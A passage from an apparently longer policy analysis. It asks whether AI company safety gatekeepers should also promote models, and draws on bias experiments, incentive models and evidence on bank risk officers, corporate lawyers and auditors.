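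Commitment can also change how much evidence a person demands. Moore and Loewenstein, drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, write that people ask "Can I believe it?" of a conclusion they like and "Must I believe it?" of one they dislike. Robert Lund described a similar shift in the burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch. A gatekeeper who treats a launch as settled may shift the burden of proof in this way without being asked to.

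### Whether experience protects people

Debaters with more than the median years of practice showed less than half as large a gap on factual statements as the rest, but their confidence in their assigned side was just as biased. In the audit experiment, neither age nor years in the profession made a difference.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which litigants and their lawyers often turned down settlement offers that were better than what they then got in court. The lawyers' years of experience did not affect the error rate. Lawyers do learn how their cases end, which gives them some chance to correct their judgement. But a gatekeeper who approves a model after estimating a 1% chance of disaster will usually see nothing go wrong even if the true chance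 is 5%, so the outcome will usually not reveal the mistake.

Laboratory experiments may, however, exaggerate the problem. Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations across seven earlier experiments, in which people bargained, gave financial advice or tried to impress others. In their own study of experienced people in a familiar setting, the average was 0.18 standard deviations. They suspect that researchers tend to choose topics on which people are easy to sway, and that journals are more likely to publish large effects. The 0.87 figure is a simple average rather than a formal meta-analysis, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply the largest laboratory figures to a company.

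Averages can also hide differences between people. The 30-point gap among Spamann's law students could mean that everyone leaned somewhat, but he points out that it is also consistent with 70% of them having no bias. If only some gatekeepers are biased, a firm would gain more from using several reviewers than from trying to make one reviewer slightly more objective.

### Warnings, incentives and listing weaknesses

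Researchers have tried several ways to correct the bias in people who keep their role. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports the last experiment in the table below, which used the motorcycle lawsuit again, this time with 98 business students. The researchers asked half of them to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| Remedy | Researchers | Effect on the bias |
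|---|---|---|
| Reminder to answer as a neutral observer | Spamann | Gap between sides of 26 points with it and 31 without, too close to distinguish |
| Telling people about the bias | Babcock and Loewenstein | None |
| Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 | Schwardmann and colleagues | None on facts; perhaps a smaller gap in confidence |
| Offering €100 for an accurate prediction | Engel and Glöckner | None |
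| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Babcock and colleagues | Gap between sides fell from $21,783 to $4,676 |

Warnings seem to fail because people apply them to others. Participants who learned about the bias expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Listing weaknesses instead makes people look for evidence they would otherwise neglect. Of the pairs who made lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest.

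Companies could easily ask a gatekeeper to write the case against a launch, but they should not expect such a large effect. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers who tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases could not reproduce the effect, and suggested that people with more at stake are harder to influence. In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment with 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of what a court would award, but not in opinions about what a fair settlement would be.

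That difference could matter for launches, because estimating the probability of serious harm is like predicting the court's award, while deciding how much risk is acceptable is more like deciding what is fair. If the comparison holds, writing the case against a launch might correct a gatekeeper's estimate of the risk without changing a relaxed threshold for blocking the launch.

### Accountability and disclosure

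Having to justify a decision can improve it, but only under certain conditions. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they do not know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views towards it. When they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already said.

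Most of these conditions are missing when a safety lead reports to an executive who is publicly promising a launch. The executive may be well informed, but the safety lead knows which answer the executive wants. Moore and colleagues cite a similar result for auditors, who are more likely to issue a favourable report when they feel accountable to the client rather than to colleagues in their own firm. A gatekeeper who must defend the model to journalists after approving it is also accountable, but at that stage accountability mostly makes people better at defending their decision. Review by outside experts before the recommendation is final would come closer to the conditions that help, provided the experts don't share their views until the gatekeeper has written down a view.

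Disclosing the conflict can backfire, though it looks easier than other remedies. A company could state in its safety report that the person who approved the model also promotes it, so that readers can make allowances. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers gave even higher figures when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised made some allowance, but too little, and ended up with worse guesses.

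The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected. Either would be a more deliberate distortion than self-persuasion, and a gatekeeper writing a detailed technical report has less room for it than someone naming a single number. Unlike the participants, a board that learns of a conflict can also ask someone else. Disclosure is more useful to people who can do that than to readers of a published report, who have no other assessment to turn to and no good way of knowing how much to discount the one they have.

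## How pay, careers and access to information affect the decision to block

A gatekeeper can judge a model's risk correctly and still approve a launch they should block because they would benefit from it personally, perhaps through a bonus, a promotion or a well-received talk. Such rewards raise the level of risk the gatekeeper will accept, even if they haven't persuaded themselves that the risk is smaller than it is. A simple mathematical model shows how far that level could rise.

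### A model of the blocking threshold

Suppose a launch is worth B to the company but has probability p of causing serious harm, which would cost the company H. Launching is then worth B − pH on average, so the company should block when p is greater than B/H. If B is $10 million and H is $1 billion, it should block any launch with more than a 1% chance of serious harm.

The gatekeeper cares about the company's result, but less than about their own. Let w be the weight they give it, whether because they own shares or because they are loyal. They also gain m from any launch and lose r if harm follows. A launch is therefore worth w(B − pH) + m − pr to them, and they block only when

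p > (wB + m) / (wH + r)

Let w be 0.01, so that a $100 gain for the company matters to the gatekeeper as much as $1 of their own. If they have no other personal stake, m and r are both zero and their threshold is 0.1/10, or 1%, the same as the company's. A promotional role that makes each launch worth an extra 0.1, or $100,000, to them raises their threshold to 0.2/10, or 2%, if they lose nothing personally when a launch goes wrong. They would then approve a launch with a 1.5% risk, even though such a launch would cost the company $5 million on average.

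These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company. The model assumes that the gatekeeper knows p exactly, weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability, and loses the whole value of a launch by blocking it. In practice, a block often only delays the launch, so the gatekeeper loses less.

The threshold doubles here because m equals wB, the gatekeeper's stake in the launch's value to the company. When r is zero, a promotional role multiplies the threshold by 1 + m/(wB), however large the possible harm. Giving the gatekeeper more shares therefore helps somewhat. Raising w to 0.02 lowers the threshold from 2% to 1.5%. But more shares only bring the gatekeeper's threshold closer to the company's, which may itself be too high. A company that pays for only a tenth of the damage it causes will tolerate about ten times as much risk as it would if it paid for all of it.

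The gain m can be reputation as well as money. Colleagues, journalists and future employers notice a successful launch, and a gatekeeper who helped to present it gets some of the credit. A correct block is much harder to put on a CV, because the harm it prevented never happened.

### Making the gatekeeper pay for harm

In this example, a personal loss of r = 10 brings the threshold back to 1%, since 0.2/20 is 0.01. More generally, a promotional role leaves the threshold unchanged when m/r equals B/H. For that to hold here, the gatekeeper would have to lose 100 times as much from a disaster as they gain from a launch, which means a $10 million loss against a $100,000 gain.

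Few employees have that much to lose. If the company's worst penalty is dismissal, and dismissal costs the employee $1 million, the threshold falls only from 2% to about 1.8%. For a harm 100 times as expensive, the necessary penalty would be $1 billion. Personal penalties are therefore least adequate for the catastrophes that gatekeepers at frontier developers are supposed to prevent, and weaker still if the harm may appear only after the gatekeeper has left.

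Inderst (2010), in *Misselling (financial) products*, found a related limit for firms that advise customers through an agent such as a mortgage broker. A firm that relies on commissions and the threat of firing can raise the standard of advice only so far. Up to that limit, higher commissions improve the advice, presumably because a well-paid agent has more to lose by being fired. A generous salary could also give a gatekeeper more to lose, without rewarding launches.

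A firm can also cancel out a penalty that someone else imposes. *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) models firms that use bonuses to steer advisers towards their products. When the advisers' liability rises, the firms raise the bonuses and the advice stays just as biased. In the launch example, if a regulator imposed a penalty of 10, the company could restore the 2% threshold by raising m from 0.1 to 0.3. It would have reason to do so if outsiders bore most of the harm.

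Even a company that bears all the losses from bad approvals might accept some of them. In *Misselling through Agents* (2008), Inderst and Ottaviani studied sales agents who look for customers and also advise them on whether the product is suitable. Firms in their model weigh the losses from unsuitable sales against the cost of motivating agents to sell. An AI company could make the same calculation about a safety lead who is also its most convincing spokesperson.

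Promoting a model may also increase the gatekeeper's penalty for a disaster, because a disaster embarrasses anyone who has publicly vouched for the model. If promotion adds more than 100 times as much to r as to m, it makes the gatekeeper stricter, although even a large penalty doesn't correct a mistaken estimate of the risk. An increase that large seems unlikely for most people, but the possibility means that the direction of the effect depends on the size of the two stakes rather than on the job title.

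### When a separate gatekeeper knows less

Taking promotion away from a gatekeeper removes m, but it may also cut them off from people who know about the model's problems. To compare the two effects, suppose 100 launches come up for review. Ten carry a 5% risk of harm, ten carry 1.5% and eighty carry 0.1%. With B and H as before, each 5% launch loses 40 on average, each 1.5% launch loses 5 and each 0.1% launch gains 9, so the company should block the twenty riskier launches.

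A gatekeeper with a dual mandate and a 2% threshold blocks the ten worst launches but clears the ten at 1.5%, for a total loss of 50. A separate gatekeeper has the right threshold but mistakes a share q of the twenty risky launches for safe ones. If it misses the same share of each group, the total loss is 450q. Separation therefore reduces the loss only if 450q is less than 50, which means the separate gatekeeper must miss fewer than one in nine risky launches.

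That standard is demanding because serious misses cause much larger losses than marginal ones. Clearing one 5% launch by mistake causes a loss of 40, nearly as much as clearing all ten at 1.5%. The result also depends heavily on how much the gatekeeper gains from a launch, as the table shows in the cases where r is zero.

| Gain from each launch (m) | Threshold | Risky launches cleared | Expected loss | Separation pays if the separate gatekeeper misses |
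|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.4% | None | 0 | Never pays |
| 0.1 | 2% | Ten at 1.5% | 50 | Fewer than one in nine |
| 0.3 | 4% | Ten at 1.5% | 50 | Fewer than one in nine |
| 0.5 | 6% | All twenty | 450 | Anything short of all twenty |

A small promotional stake does no damage here because no launch has a risk between 1% and 1.4%. A large stake makes the gatekeeper useless, so almost any independent reviewer would be an improvement. A company deciding whether to separate the jobs would need to know how many of its launches are close calls and how strongly its gatekeepers want launches to go ahead.

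### Why people tell friendly monitors more

The launch team may withhold information from a gatekeeper who seems likely to block. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) analyses this problem for company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. The chief executive knows things about the company that directors cannot easily find out. Sharing this information leads to better advice, but it also helps the directors overrule the chief executive, who values being in control. Independent directors are more willing to overrule the chief executive, so confiding in them is riskier.

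In the model, the chief executive shares information with the board up to a certain level of board independence and withholds it above that level. Chief executives who care little about control will share it even with a fully independent board. With other chief executives, shareholders have to choose between a board just friendly enough to be told the information and an independent one that has to rely on what it can find out itself, and the friendly board is sometimes better for them.

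For launches, this would mean q could jump when a company makes its gatekeeper a little more independent. Real colleagues probably change their behavior less abruptly, since they can share some problems and hide others. Still, the model gives a reason to worry that a new, stricter gatekeeper will hear less than the old one did.

A chief executive confides in directors because their advice is useful. A safety team can also give useful advice, by helping the launch team design safeguards, without presenting the model to customers. The comparison with company boards is therefore a weaker argument for letting gatekeepers promote products than it first appears. Promoting the model might make the safety team seem friendlier, but mainly because the team would be less likely to block the launch.

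Adams and Ferreira also considered companies with two boards, as in Germany, with one board advising and the other monitoring. They assumed that the advisers do not pass on what they hear to the monitors. The chief executive then tells the advisers everything but may withhold information from the monitors. Shareholders do better with two boards when the chief executive cares strongly about control, and with one board otherwise. An AI company could similarly place safety advisers in the launch team and leave approval to someone else, but the approver might have to decide with less information than the advisers have.

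Safety staff at AI companies can test a model themselves, whereas many company directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and depend on the chief executive for information. But safety staff still need the launch team to tell them who will use the model, what went wrong in development and which safeguards are unfinished. In the board model, fewer companies are better off with friendly directors when the board is more likely to learn the facts without the chief executive's help. Guaranteed access to models and records should likewise reduce the disadvantages of an independent gatekeeper.

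All of this would be hard to check by comparing companies. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a board's membership and actions are determined jointly, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either. Companies with friendly gatekeepers may have chosen them because information was especially hard to get. Their launch records could then look worse than other companies' even if friendliness had helped.

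### Time spent on work that shows

The comparison so far assumes that a gatekeeper with a dual mandate notices every risky launch, but promotion takes time they could have spent on testing. If they miss one in ten of the 5% launches, their total loss rises from 50 to 90. A separate gatekeeper can then miss up to a fifth of the risky launches before doing worse than the one with the dual mandate.

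Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why the testing is likely to suffer. They studied jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest case, a worker divides their effort between a task the employer can measure and an essential one it cannot. The worker will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and does not mind how they divide it. Any bonus for the measurable task, however small, then leads them to put all their effort into that task. The essential task is left undone, so the work as a whole is worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker would happily accept variable pay.

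Promotional work is fairly easy to measure, because a company can count customers, press coverage and on-time launches. The quality of a safety assessment is much harder to measure. If a gatekeeper wrongly clears ten launches that each have a 1.5% risk of causing harm, there is still about an 86% chance that none of them does. In that case, a manager who looks only at results would probably conclude that the assessments were good.

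Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the all-or-nothing result by assuming that time spent on one task replaces time spent on the other. When doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one can help both. For example, a safety lead who learns from customers how they use a model may find it easier to design good tests. Rewarding promotional work helps in this way only if that work makes the safety work easier for the person doing both. It isn't enough that the company benefits from having both done.

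The same theory supports separating the two tasks when they compete. If an employer can divide many small tasks between two equally able workers, it should make each task one person's responsibility. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get the easiest ones and stronger incentives. An AI company could then pay its sales staff large commissions without drawing anyone away from testing.

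An employer can also motivate someone to do a task by removing the rewards for competing ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why people whose work is hard to measure often face strict limits on what else they may do. No company knows how to calculate a bonus for good safety assessments, but banning assessors from promotional work could partly serve the same purpose.

They acknowledge that their model assumes employers can divide up work more freely than they really can. On a production line, for instance, speed and quality often depend on the same person. Similarly, the staff who build a model's safeguards may be the only people who can explain them to customers. If so, separating those duties would cost more than the theory assumes.

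### Paying someone to argue against a launch

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for dividing the work, based on rewards for finding evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument. A decision-maker often needs evidence both for and against a proposal but can only reward people according to the final decision, because nobody can verify how good the evidence was.

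Suppose an AI company will release a model in restricted form by default. Strong evidence of safety would lead to a full release, and strong evidence of danger would lead to no release. If the company finds both or neither, it keeps to the restricted release. It pays an investigator a bonus when its decision departs from the default.

If each search has a 60% chance of finding something, an investigator who looks only for evidence of danger earns the bonus 60% of the time. One who also looks for evidence of safety earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search takes more work and makes the bonus less likely, so a single investigator has no reason to do it.

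Using two investigators solves this problem if each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way. Each then has a 24% chance of success, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of searching is enough to make the work worthwhile. Courts divide the work similarly between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither of whom has to be impartial.

A company that followed this logic would have one person argue for a launch and another against it. But the chief executive hearing them would have a stake in the decision, unlike a neutral judge in court.

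The argument is also weaker if advocates can hide what they find. Beniers and colleagues assume they cannot, but someone who earns a bonus for blocks has little reason to report a reassuring test. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds a similar trade-off without any bonus, in a model where an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information, but discloses less of it. A sceptical gatekeeper might therefore overlook fewer dangers but give the chief executive a one-sided account.

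Beniers and colleagues show that a company can save money by having the two advocates work in turn and setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first has found. When both search at once and one finds something early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the default. To keep the other advocate working, the company has to pay for the default outcome as well, which sometimes rewards people who have done nothing. But when the advocates work in turn, the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

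Either advocate can go first in their model. Product managers in the experiments held on to favourable early beliefs, which suggests starting with the safety side. An earlier model by Rotemberg and Saloner, which Beniers and colleagues describe, also supports this order. In that model, a firm that already leans towards one option saves effort by first asking for evidence for the other, and looking further only if it finds some.

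### What the threshold model leaves out

A company could also keep both gatekeepers and let either one block a launch. The gatekeeper with the dual mandate would still stop all the 5% launches, and the separate one would catch most of those at 1.5%. The expected loss would be 50q, less than with either person alone unless the separate gatekeeper misses everything or nothing. Two separate gatekeepers could also catch some of each other's misses. If their mistakes were unrelated and each missed a third of the risky launches, the pair would miss one in nine. In practice they would probably read the same test results and make many of the same mistakes.

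Repeated launches could restrain a biased gatekeeper. *A Theory of Advocates* models a planner who takes advice from someone with an interest in the decision and learns each time how accurate the advice was, which makes self-serving advice less attractive to give. Serious harm is too rare to provide much of this feedback, but smaller failures could, if the company compares them with the gatekeeper's predictions. Repetition can also discourage blocking, because a gatekeeper who blocks one launch will need the same team's cooperation on the next.

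Reputation could change m and r in either direction. If other AI companies prefer to hire people who have released successful products, blocking a launch is bad for a gatekeeper's career. If they value caution, approving a launch that goes wrong does more damage to that career. The company's reputation can also suffer, because customers and regulators may distrust an approval from someone who also sells the product, even when the approval is correct.

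The examples also leave out gatekeepers who block too much. Someone who would lose 10 if harm followed but gains nothing personally from a launch has a threshold of 0.5%, half what it should be. This doesn't change the result in the example, because none of the 100 launches has a risk between 0.5% and 1%. But a separate gatekeeper could also mistake safe launches for dangerous ones, and the company would lose 9 each time. Even if the gatekeeper caught every risky launch, wrongly blocking six of the 80 safe ones would lose the company 54, more than it gained by separating the jobs.

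## Compliance, legal and risk officers with a commercial role

Nobody has measured the threshold model's quantities at an AI company, but banks and listed companies keep records that approximate them. These records show which loans defaulted, which frauds ended in court, and whether the people who gave approval also had a stake in the business growing.

### Company lawyers who join the top team

A company's top lawyer, the general counsel, has to stop it from breaking the law and increasingly also helps to plan its strategy. For example, before engineers develop a self-driving car, the general counsel might assess what the company would owe if the car crashed. In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) followed more than 3,000 large American companies from 1995 to 2012. By 2012, 44% of them had a lawyer among their best-paid executives.

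The researchers divided the lawyers' gatekeeping into compliance and monitoring. Compliance covers accounting rules and insider trading, where the general counsel signs the forms and can be personally liable. Monitoring covers most other legal risks to the company, from misleading investors to infringing patents, and lawyers have more freedom to decide how much time to spend on it.

Morse and her co-authors compared 536 companies that hired an executive lawyer with 792 similar companies that did not. In the two years after the hire, compliance failures fell by about 50% and monitoring failures by 32%, relative to the other companies. Having a senior lawyer with some commercial duties therefore seems much better than having none. The comparison doesn't show whether a senior lawyer without those duties would have done better.

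Companies choose when to hire, so this was not an experiment. The researchers argue that companies expecting legal trouble are the most likely to hire, which would make the lawyers look less effective than they are. The lawyers would look more effective than they are if companies hired them as part of a broader effort to improve conduct, but the researchers found no sign that boards became more independent at the same time. Another weakness is that the count of breaches leaves out securities suits that courts dismissed, so a skilled lawyer could lower the count by getting suits dismissed as well as by preventing fraud.

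They then looked at what happened when a general counsel's pay depended more on the share price, comparing those hired from law firms with those hired from other companies. The researchers assumed that lawyers fresh from a law firm would at first respond less to share-based pay, because they still thought like outside lawyers and did not yet know the business. If such pay draws lawyers away from monitoring, the effect should be stronger among those who came from other companies. The researchers found this difference for securities fraud.

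In one study, about 5.4% of companies had an episode of securities fraud in a given year before hiring an executive lawyer. The hire typically cut that by 1.7 percentage points. But 1.3 points of this improvement were lost when the lawyer came from another company and held shares and options that gained about $22,000 more than average for each 1% rise in the share price. The study's abstract describes this loss as "preventing 25% fewer breaches", where the 25% is a share of the original fraud rate, not of the benefit. Fraud fell by 31% with a typical executive lawyer and by only 7% with one on high share-based pay, so about three-quarters of the benefit disappeared. An earlier draft, *Executive Gatekeepers* (2015), put the loss at two-thirds or more.

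Share-based pay had no detectable effect on compliance, probably because the personal penalties are severe. The researchers cite a study in which 93% of the people American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation lost their jobs. In the incentive model, *r* is large for the duties a lawyer signs for and small for the rest. AI companies could ask a named gatekeeper to sign each safety assessment, but this might have little effect without a comparable penalty.

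The finding on pay is only suggestive. It depends on the assumption about law-firm lawyers, and the effect on general lawsuits was not statistically significant in the strictest test. There was also only weak evidence that the lawyers had spent the time on business development instead. Because share-based pay is not a promotional role, the result is more direct evidence of the risk of giving gatekeepers shares than of having them promote products.

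### Adding sales to a screener's job

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a 2005 pilot in New England in which an American bank added a promotional role to the gatekeeping job of about half of its small-business loan officers. The officers had long earned a fixed salary for screening loan applications, and those in the pilot also had to seek new business. The bank cut their salary to 80% of its old level and added a monthly bonus. Three-quarters of the bonus depended on how much and how often they lent, and the rest on how fast they decided.

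The bank wanted new customers, but applications did not rise relative to those of officers outside the pilot. Approved loans rose by 28% and were 15% larger on average. In 17% of cases the bank lent more than the borrower had asked for, compared with 3% among the other officers. The loans defaulted 24% more often.

The approved loans looked as safe on paper as before, since neither credit scores nor the officers' own risk ratings had fallen. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the bank had kept its standard but now relied more on hard facts such as credit scores and less on the officer's impression of the borrower, to stop officers from pushing bad applications through. Applications that looked good on paper now passed even when an officer's doubts would once have led to a rejection.

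An employer may stop trusting the judgement of a gatekeeper who also sells, and then loses information even when that judgement is sound. The threshold model leaves this effect out. AI companies would be especially vulnerable to it when test scores are largely inconclusive and experts have to interpret them, which Anthropic has said was the case for some of its recent assessments.

The loan officers decided on loans together with their branch manager, but this did not prevent the damage. The manager received no bonus for volume, and the manager's pay and prospects depended on how well the loans turned out. But the manager presumably knew the borrower mainly through the loan officer.

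The pilot supports a causal reading fairly well, though the bank did not assign officers at random. It divided them by which old personnel computer system they were on, and the two groups' applications and loans had not differed significantly in the year before. The bigger problem is that the bank changed the officers' duties and pay at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In an experiment at an Indian bank, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing calculated risk-taking*, found that bonuses for volume alone made loan officers approve more loans of lower quality. Officers with strong incentives to approve also gave applications better risk ratings, which suggests that pay can change a gatekeeper's stated estimate of risk as well as the threshold for approval. The bonus may therefore explain much of what happened in New England, and a safety lead who speaks at launches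 on a fixed salary might be affected less.

### A second reviewer who does not sell

A large European bank kept paying its loan officers more when they lent more, but gave risk managers on fixed salaries the final say on mortgage applications that its computer flagged as risky. If too many borrowers defaulted, colleagues blamed the risk managers, not the loan officers. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, used about 75,000 applications from 2008 to 2011 to measure the risk managers' effect.

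Because risk managers saw the riskier applications, he compared loans on either side of the sharp cut-off that the bank used to decide which ones they reviewed. The bank moved that cut-off in May 2009. After that, for loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value, a loan officer could approve an application rated 5 on the bank's scale, but one rated 6, which is slightly riskier, had to go to a risk manager. Within two years, 4.36% of the loans rated 5 had defaulted, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6. Before May 2009, when neither group went to a risk manager, the default rate showed no such drop between 5 and 6.

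Berg estimated that the risk managers cut defaults by more than half, after adjusting for the normal rise in defaults as ratings worsen. Loan officers sometimes changed the figures in an application to avoid sending it to a risk manager. The bank's system had stored every version, so Berg could classify applications by their original figures, and the result held.

Berg's study is the strongest causal evidence on bank gatekeepers here, but it shows what a separate gatekeeper with a veto adds, not how selling affects a gatekeeper. Any second review might have caught some bad loans. The effect was just as large when the loan officer was experienced, which makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation, but Berg had no comparison group of second reviewers who were also paid to lend. DeYoung (2014), who discussed the study in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called such results large and very robust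 but wanted to know more about what explained them.

The study is also relevant to the fear that a separate gatekeeper will know too little. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. Besides the documents, they relied on emails and calls with the loan officer who wanted the loan approved. In a talk on the study, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who argues against making someone a saint and differs from the other side in incentives, not in knowing more. Different incentives were enough at this bank, but they may not be enough for a safety team reviewing a new AI model, because a launch team has more say over what goes into its file than a loan officer, whose mortgage files contain much the same documents every time.

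The veto meant giving up profit on the rejected loans, but it probably saved the bank a little more than that in losses. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, partly because of an implicit commitment to accept a certain share. By the formula in Berg's 2014 draft, about 10% of the loans they rejected would have defaulted within two years (the draft itself gives 15%). The bank expected to recover about 70% of a defaulted loan, so it would have lost roughly 1.5% a year on these loans, against a profit margin of about 1%.

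### Rank and reporting lines

At the top of a bank, a risk officer's power depends more on rank and on who their boss is than on a formal veto. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of this power for 72 large American banking groups. It combines six facts:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives
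- how their pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

Banks with a higher index had smaller losses on their shares' worst trading days. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, went with losses 5.4% smaller in comparisons between banks and 13.2% smaller in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. Banks that had a high index before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

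A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a higher rank, even if the rank itself doesn't reduce risk. Comparing the same bank over time removes lasting differences in culture, but not a change of attitude after a bad year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the effect of the officer's rank is very hard to separate from the effect of a change in attitude. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* points out that some banks might instead take more risk because they trust the oversight.

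They also found that the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI companies to learn from near misses. Investors did not reward a strong risk function in normal years either, since banks with a higher index had better share returns only during the crisis.

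The index measures how important risk officers are, not whether they are free of commercial pressure. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) came closer to measuring that freedom by looking at reporting lines. From July 2007 to December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than comparable banks, while returns were about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

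These figures are weaker support for keeping gatekeepers out of the chief executive's reporting line than they appear. Only 85 banks disclosed enough to be included, and the risk officer reported to the board at just seven of them and to the chief executive at six. A couple of unusual banks could have produced either result. The researchers also say they had no valid way to rule out other differences between the banks as the cause. Reporting to the board may still be good advice, but this sample is too small to establish that.

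### Auditors who expect to become managers

Internal auditors check their own company's accounts and controls. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites an industry report that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into management jobs later. An auditor with those prospects has no commercial role yet, but may soon work for the people whose work they are checking.

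Christ and her co-authors interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of board audit committees, then tested their findings on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had worse financial reporting than those that did not, but some safeguards reduced the difference, including stable leadership of the audit team and closer oversight by the audit committee. Companies choose whether to rotate auditors, so rotation may not be the cause of the worse reporting.

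FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* summarizes the Institute of Internal Auditors' advice for companies where even the head of audit rotates. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate that person, and should look especially closely at audits of the department they came from and expect to return to. An AI company could apply the same rule to an evaluator who hopes to run a product team. A ban on holding both jobs at once would miss this conflict, because the evaluator doesn't have the second job yet.

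### One person as general counsel and compliance officer

American regulators and lawyers have argued for decades over whether a company's general counsel should also run compliance. Health regulators are the firmest opponents. In 1998, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services warned in guidance for hospitals that it was risky to place compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief. The inspector general's office went further in its 2023 general guidance, advising that compliance officers should neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department, and should not give the organization legal or financial advice.

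That guidance is voluntary, but regulators have required separation at companies that broke the law. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle claims that it had illegally promoted the painkiller Bextra and other medicines. The corporate integrity agreement it signed at the same time barred its chief compliance officer from being, or reporting to, the general counsel or chief financial officer.

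The case for separating compliance from legal is that a general counsel has to defend the company, and so may prefer not to look for violations or may keep any findings confidential, whereas a compliance officer should look for problems and report them. This role conflict is only partly promotional, because a general counsel, like a promoter, wants the company to look good but doesn't need any particular product to launch.

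The Justice Department is more flexible. The September 2024 version of its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use when deciding on charges and penalties, does not require any one structure. Prosecutors ask where compliance sits, whom it reports to, whether its head has other roles and why the company chose that arrangement. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns. An AI company could usefully ask itself that last question, since the answer depends on what compliance concerns have stopped or changed rather than on the organization chart.

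In *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), the law professor Michele DeStefano argued against the trend towards separating compliance from the legal department. She thought separation might not improve behaviour, because that depends on whether employees take the rules seriously, which a new department doesn't make them do. Separation could even do harm if it leaves compliance staff with less influence than the lawyers had, or lets the lawyers treat compliance as somebody else's job.

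In the executive-lawyer study, breaches fell after companies brought a lawyer into the top team, which supports DeStefano's point about influence. But much of the reduction in fraud disappeared when the lawyer's pay depended heavily on the share price, so influence may not be enough without some protection from commercial rewards. The study did not compare companies that combined the two posts with companies that split them, so the dispute remains open. The dispute is likely to matter for AI companies, because the technology sector appears to be ahead of others in giving general counsels wider roles, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The General Counsel Elevation Sensation*.

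### HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed from Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through government support and a takeover by Lloyds. Over the next few years, its corporate lending division alone lost about £25 billion on bad loans, roughly a fifth of what it had lent.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that successive directors of group risk lacked experience in running a risk function, and that the lending divisions held the real power. The directors also knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. The commission considered the weak risk function an important reason why top management did not properly check the riskiest lending. In a joint report in 2015, Britain's two main financial regulators likewise described a culture in which people saw risk management as a constraint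 on the business.

Paul Moore was HBOS's head of regulatory risk until the bank dismissed him in 2004. He later told Parliament that he had warned of an out-of-control sales culture, and complained that a manager from the sales side with no background in risk had then taken charge of group risk. The accounting firm KPMG investigated for HBOS and rejected his claims about his dismissal. His warnings were mainly about selling to ordinary customers, but corporate lending caused the largest losses. His story is evidence of how HBOS treated an objector, but it doesn't show that the bank would have survived if it had kept him.

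The inquiries establish who ran group risk, how little standing they had and where their careers were heading. All of this was true before the crash, but the claim that a better-placed risk director would have blocked the loans relies on hindsight. The board had approved the growth strategy and regulators had not stopped it, so an independent risk director would have had to argue against both while profits were still rising.

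### Credit Suisse and Archegos

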